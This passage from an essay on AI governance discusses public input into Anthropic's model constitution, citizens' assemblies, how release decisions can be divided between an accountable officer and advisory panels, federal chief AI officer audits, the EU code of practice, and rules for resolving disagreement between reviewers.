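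Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's short statements but do not discuss them. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The software sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns, and the researchers looked for statements that both groups supported.

Polis scores each statement roughly by multiplying the groups' levels of agreement. A statement supported by 90% of one group and 40% of the other scores 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36. A statement supported by 65% of each group has the same average but scores 0.42, so it ranks higher. This rule stops an enthusiastic faction from winning on its own, but it tends to leave out divisive questions, which may be the ones where developers most need guidance. For example, participants split over whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty, and neither position made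 it into the final list.

About half the ideas in the public's list overlapped with Anthropic's, but the public put more emphasis on balanced information and accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers then trained one model on each list. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who chatted with them found them equally helpful and harmless. They also reflected similar political views. The model trained on the public's list showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test.

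This is good evidence that a company can use public input in training without making its model less capable, but weaker evidence that the public was in charge. The researchers limited the exercise to Americans, screened for people with some familiarity with AI, wrote the first statements, removed ones they thought irrelevant or unworkable, and reworded the rest as instructions for training. Most of these choices were probably sensible, but a different team could have chosen differently and ended up with a different list.

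Anthropic kept its own constitution rather than adopting the public's, but when it released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research, on disability rights. That is a small result for the work of 1,000 people, but it supports the claim that the public knows things developers overlook, since the company evidently thought its own list had lacked something important.

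### What a lottery protects against, and what it leaves open

Small assemblies are less reliable at finding such knowledge. If 2% of the population uses a wheelchair, a random group of 60 has a 30% chance of including no wheelchair users, whereas a group of 1,000 is almost certain to include some. But 1,000 people cannot easily hold one conversation, so an organiser who wants both breadth and discussion may have to run a large survey before the assembly.

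A lottery makes bribery more difficult, because a company cannot cultivate members for years before anyone knows who they will be. Members also cannot hope to make a career of the post. But people choose whether to accept the invitation, which weakens this protection. Suppose that 5% of the public works for or invests heavily in AI companies. A random assembly of 60 would include about three of them. If they are four times as likely as others to accept, it will include about ten. Matching members by age and region would not correct this, so organisers would have to ask about financial ties.

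The sponsor of a citizens' assembly would usually be easier to influence than its members. Whoever sets the question can ask how companies should label AI-generated images without asking whether they should build more powerful models, and whoever picks the experts can leave out the critics. Organisers can reduce this risk by publishing the briefing material, having people from opposing sides approve it, and letting members call their own witnesses.

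The sponsor also decides whether the recommendations have any effect, and results outside AI have varied widely. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended liberalising the country's abortion law in 2017. The government put the question to a referendum the next year, and 66% of voters agreed. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter". He rejected three of its 149 proposals straight away, and the government later weakened or dropped many others. In 2021, members gave the government's response an average grade of 3.3 out of 10.

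Macron's promise at least gave the French members something to hold him to. An AI company that consults the public without saying in advance what it will do with the answers gives up very little, and may gain a reputation for listening. A useful minimum would be to promise a published reply to each recommendation by a fixed date, with reasons for any refusal and the name of the executive who decided.

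Assembly members cannot sensibly be held accountable for results. Their role ends after the last session, so nobody can dismiss them or ask them to correct a recommendation that turns out badly. Punishing people for advice they gave after a few weekends of study would also be unfair and would discourage others from taking part. A permanent assembly with rotating members could at least follow up on earlier members' advice. The German-speaking community of Belgium has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019, which sets the topics for separate assemblies and monitors what politicians do with the assemblies' recommendations, but it cannot make politicians comply.

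## Designs that combine one answerable person with a group

The Belgian arrangement assigns advising, monitoring and deciding to different people. An institution can divide oversight of an AI model similarly, because the work involves five separate functions: proposing a model for release and supplying the evidence, advising, vetoing, deciding, and answering for the result.

One person can answer for a decision that a group makes, though people usually expect whoever decides to answer for it. Phillips points out that the chair of the US Federal Reserve is only one member of the committee that sets interest rates, yet Congress expects the chair to explain the committee's policy. This gives Congress one person to question, although it would be unfair to punish a chair for a vote she had lost.

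### One release, divided among five parties

Suppose engineers want to release a model that gives slight help to someone making a pathogen. Their company could divide the decision like this.

1. The head of engineering submits the test results and signs a statement that nothing relevant is missing.

2. A panel of five experts has ten days to give advice. Members write down their views before they discuss the model, and the panel records its vote and any dissents.

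3. A named safety officer approves or refuses the release. Her written reasons must respond to the dissents.

4. If she approves, the head of security has two days to order a delay of up to 14 days for further tests. He can do this once per model, and afterwards the officer decides again.

5. Six months later, an auditor who took no part in the decision checks the records and reports to the board.

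| What went wrong | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| The file left out a worrying test result | The head of engineering |
| The file showed a flaw that the panel missed | The members who advised release, and the officer if she should have seen it too |
| The panel warned of a danger and the officer approved the model anyway | The officer |
| The officer refused a safe model | The officer, and any members who gave her careless advice |
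| The head of security ignored new evidence, or ordered a pointless delay | The head of security |
| The officer stopped giving proper reasons and nobody noticed | The officer and the auditor |
| The officer never had enough time or information to judge | The board, which designed her job |

The officer answers for most of these failures. The recorded dissents make it harder for her to plead ignorance, but they also protect her if she gave a good reply to a warning that only later proved right. It would be fairly easy to judge from such a record whether she took reasonable steps, a test like the one in Britain's Senior Managers Regime.

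The head of security should need less evidence to delay a release than to veto it permanently. Suppose each day of delay does 1 unit of harm, releasing a dangerous model would do 500, and the extra tests catch half of all dangerous models. A 14-day delay does 14 units of harm and prevents an average of 250 multiplied by the chance that the model is dangerous, so it is worthwhile if that chance is above 5.6%. If the model is safe, the public loses two weeks' use of it. But the officer can ignore the test results and release the model on the fifteenth day, so the head of security should be able to appeal to the board about the worst dangers.

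In *Designing AI Governance Structures*, a guide from the University of Technology Sydney, Spink and Davis (2025) suggest that a small company have a single accountable executive with a small working group or outside advisers. They recommend writing down who can approve, veto or escalate a project. In an Australian survey they cite, 77% of organisations considered themselves capable of building AI responsibly, but only 25% had clearly assigned roles.

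### Commissions with a strong chair

Many American commissions combine one powerful person with a group, though Congress first designed them as bodies of equals. In 1949 a government task force complained that it was hard for a bureau head to report to "five or more masters". It wanted the chair to handle administration but the whole commission to keep authority over major matters. Congress then let presidents propose reorganisations that moved powers to the chairs, whom presidents usually chose. A senator from President Truman's own party accused him of wanting "one-man agencies" (Croston, 2014, *The Chairman or the Board?*).

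By Phillips's count, 49 of 82 federal commissions have a strong chair, who directs the staff and largely controls which proposals reach a vote. The Federal Election Commission is the only one where the law lets any member force a vote on any subject. In most of the others, the chair in effect controls what is proposed and can block a proposal by not bringing it to a vote.

Phillips assesses how this affects three supposed strengths of commissions. He doubts that much deliberation is lost, because three members of one party can win every vote on a five-member commission however long they debate, and expert staff argue over policies under any structure. He expects about as much continuity as under a single director, because a new chair can redirect the staff and issue guidance without a vote.

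In Phillips's analysis, a strong chair does the most damage when an industry captures her. An industry that wins over only the chair can get favourable guidance and keep unfavourable rules from reaching a vote. In a commission of equals, a captured chair could still block votes but could not direct the staff to help the industry. Phillips admits that this model is simple, and that a strong chair may resist lobbying better because she has more staff to inform her.

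The other members also cannot always raise the alarm. A congressional report in 2008 found that Kevin Martin, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission, had withheld important data from his fellow commissioners and barred career staff from talking to them without clearance. The other four often opposed him but lacked the power to stop him. An AI panel whose chair controlled the test results could still have five members and hold formal votes while the chair made the real decisions.

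A commission with a strong chair can be a reasonable design if outsiders hold the chair responsible for everything she controls, including proposals that never reach a vote. Congress then has one person to question, and the other members can warn Congress about her. Phillips would keep the chair's executive role but let members choose and replace the chair, give them more staff, and let a majority force a vote. He would also have commissions publish dissents beside their decisions. To keep dissenters from delaying decisions for long, he points to an old National Labor Relations Board rule under which the board issued a decision two weeks after the majority approved it, whether or not the dissent was ready.

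### Chief AI officers and governance boards

US federal agencies have tried a different combination for the AI systems they use. The White House Office of Management and Budget's memo *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) requires every agency to have a chief AI officer. The largest agencies must also have a governance board. The agency's second-in-command chairs the board, and the chief AI officer is vice-chair.

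The memo sets its strictest rules for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, have someone independent review it before an official accepts the risk, and stop using it if it doesn't comply. The chief AI officer can waive a safeguard only in writing and cannot delegate that decision. The officer must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary of it.

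The waiver rule is a good way to make one person answerable. But under the same memo, chief AI officers are expected to promote AI as well as oversee its risks, and agencies are supposed to let officials at the "lowest appropriate level" accept those risks. Many chief AI officers also have little time. In *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) found that 89% of the officers whom agencies had publicly named by October 2024, under an earlier version of the rules, already had another senior job. 29% were chief information officers, who may be overseeing systems that their own departments bought.

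Auditors have since found that agencies can fill the posts without doing much of the work. The Department of Agriculture appointed its chief AI officer and published its strategy, but 73 of its 82 AI uses had started without the required authorization, according to USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), a report by the department's inspector general, its internal watchdog. Authorization is a senior official's formal decision to let a system operate and to accept the risk, so nobody had formally accepted the risk of those 73 uses. The department also relied on staff to report their own AI uses once a year, which the inspectors thought could create a "false sense of security".

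The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had two AI offices, a chief AI officer's team and a National AI Institute for health care, with no formal governance relationship between them. VA clinical staff used general-purpose chat tools for tasks such as drafting medical notes. The department treated a specialised note-taking tool as high-impact, but not the chat tools that staff used for similar work. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) reports that leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and emphasised individual users' responsibility. One leader said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level".

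The two offices introduced the tools without coordinating with the department's patient-safety centre. Inspectors found no mention of AI in the system for reporting medical errors, which receives about 180,000 reports a year. That is weak evidence of safety, because the system had no category for AI and nobody could reliably identify which notes a chat tool had drafted. If a bad note harmed a patient, the clinician who used the tool would be the easiest person to blame, like the operators in Elish's moral crumple zones.

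In both departments, the gap in oversight arose before the strictest rules could apply. A chief AI officer has to justify a waiver only for a system that someone has already recognised as high-impact. The VA had decided that the chat tools were not high-impact, and the Department of Agriculture had not done or documented the required reviews for a sample of eight uses that looked as if they might be. A better rule would require a named official to sign each decision that a system is not high-impact, and an auditor to check some of those decisions.

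Other audits found unclear or missing responsibilities. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported in March 2026 that several bodies at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, had overseen individual AI uses, but none had managed AI investments across the agency. Five of its units had at least six tools from different suppliers for extracting data from paper tax forms. GAO suggested making one body responsible for spotting such overlaps, or giving each unit clearer duties. According to ExecutiveGov, late founding documents at the Pentagon caused confusion between the roles of the AI office and the chief information officer. Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025) reports that the Department of Homeland Security had a chief AI officer, working groups and task forces, but its inspector general found 20 areas to improve.

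These audits cannot show that an officer or a board alone would have done better, because auditors look for failures and had no such agencies for comparison. They do suggest that a combination works badly when nobody has to approve a system before staff start using it. The Department of Agriculture has agreed to have its chief AI officer or a delegate review a checklist before approving or denying new technology purchases. The VA has asked a workgroup co-chaired by its two AI offices to write guidance by April 2027. That should improve coordination, but the under secretary for health, who receives the workgroup's reports, would be easier to hold responsible for a missed deadline than either co-chair.

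### Three lines of defence and the EU's code

Banks and many other companies divide responsibility for risk through a model called the three lines of defence. The first line is the staff who build and run a product and are responsible for its risks. The second is specialists in risk and compliance, who set limits and challenge the first. The third is internal auditors, who check whether the other two are doing their jobs and report to the board.

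The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, uses a similar division. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models, which pose "systemic risk", meaning they could cause harm on a very large scale. A company that follows the chapter must allocate four responsibilities.

| Responsibility | Who might hold it | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
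| Owning the risk | The head of research or of products | First line |
| Supporting and monitoring its management | A chief risk officer | Second line |
| Assuring that the management is adequate | The head of internal audit | Third line |
| Overseeing the whole | A committee of the board, or an independent council | The board |

The code's standard arrangement keeps the executive who monitors the risk out of the core business that creates it. The code is clearer on this point than Anthropic's policy, which does not address whether its Responsible Scaling Officer can hold another senior post. But the code lets each company choose who makes the final decision on a release. A company could comply by requiring two people to agree, as Anthropic does, or by having one executive decide with advice from others, as OpenAI does.

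A safety officer who approves releases does not fit neatly into the second line, because she can't independently challenge her own decisions. Someone else has to challenge them, which is one reason the worked example includes an auditor. An audit six months after a release cannot undo any harm, but it can show the board, before the officer decides on the next model, that she has become careless.

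### Three rules for settling a disagreement

Dividing the functions makes disagreement more likely, so an institution also needs a rule for handling it. A co-signature rule would require both people to approve. Another rule could let one person decide but allow a second to veto the decision, with a requirement to explain any veto publicly. A third could give the decision to a group and halt the release if the group cannot decide.

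Suppose again that each reviewer independently approves 20% of dangerous models and refuses 20% of safe ones. Suppose also that having to publish reasons deters the second person from a quarter of his vetoes of dangerous models and three-quarters of his vetoes of safe ones, because mistaken objections are usually harder to defend, and that a group of three deciding by majority fails to reach a decision 20% of the time because of absences or vacancies unrelated to the model.

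| Rule | Delay | Wrong approvals | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One officer decides | Her own review | 20% | 20% |
| Two must sign | Until the slower one finishes, with no limit if they disagree | 4% | 36% |
| One decides, another can veto with public reasons | A fixed period for the veto | 8% | 24% |
| Group decides, halt if it cannot | Until the group can decide | 8.3% | 28.3% |

The co-signature rule prevents the most wrong approvals. If 100 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, it lets through four fewer dangerous models than the explained veto does, but blocks 108 more safe ones. It is therefore better than the explained veto only if a wrong approval is more than 27 times as bad as a wrong refusal.

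The case for the explained veto depends heavily on a guess about how publicity changes behaviour. A reviewer with a strong suspicion but little proof may stay silent, and he can't publish details that would help an attacker. He could publish a short summary and give the details to the board.

Most of the wrong refusals under the halting rule are delays, since the group can still approve a safe model once enough members are available. If the default were to release the model, the figures would swap, and 28.3% of dangerous models would get through. A sensible compromise is to halt the release for ten days and then pass the case to a named officer. This limits the delay and discourages members from staying away to block a model, but an executive who prefers the officer's views might try to keep the group from deciding.

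### Whether everyone relies on someone else

One objection to all these designs is that the engineers, the panel and the officer may each rely on the others to find mistakes. British banks had this problem with the "three lines of defence" model. The parliamentary commission whose report led to the Senior Managers Regime found in 2013 that the model had given banks a misplaced sense of security. It had blurred responsibilities, and staff in risk, compliance and audit had lacked the status to challenge colleagues effectively.

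The size of the problem depends on how people rely on one another. On the same figures, three careful reviewers in a row would let through only 0.8% of dangerous models. If each relaxed and missed half, together they would still miss only 12.5%, so extra checks help even when reviewers are somewhat lazy. But if the first reviewer relaxes and the other two check only that she has signed the form, half of the dangerous models get through, far more than one careful reviewer would miss.

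The best protection is probably to ask each party a separate question and record its answer. In the worked example, the head of engineering vouches that the file is complete, the panel judges the danger, and the officer decides whether the benefits justify it. None of them can properly answer by pointing to another's signature. Having panel members write down their views before they talk also makes it easier to see who read the file.

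Giving people separate questions can leave some dangers that no one examines, as happened with the VA's patient-safety centre. The board should therefore make one person responsible for the whole procedure, including dangers that fall outside everyone's task. An auditor could also test the procedure by occasionally putting a known flaw into a file. If the panel finds the flaw only when the officer has already mentioned it, the members are relying on her, and their advice adds little to her judgement.
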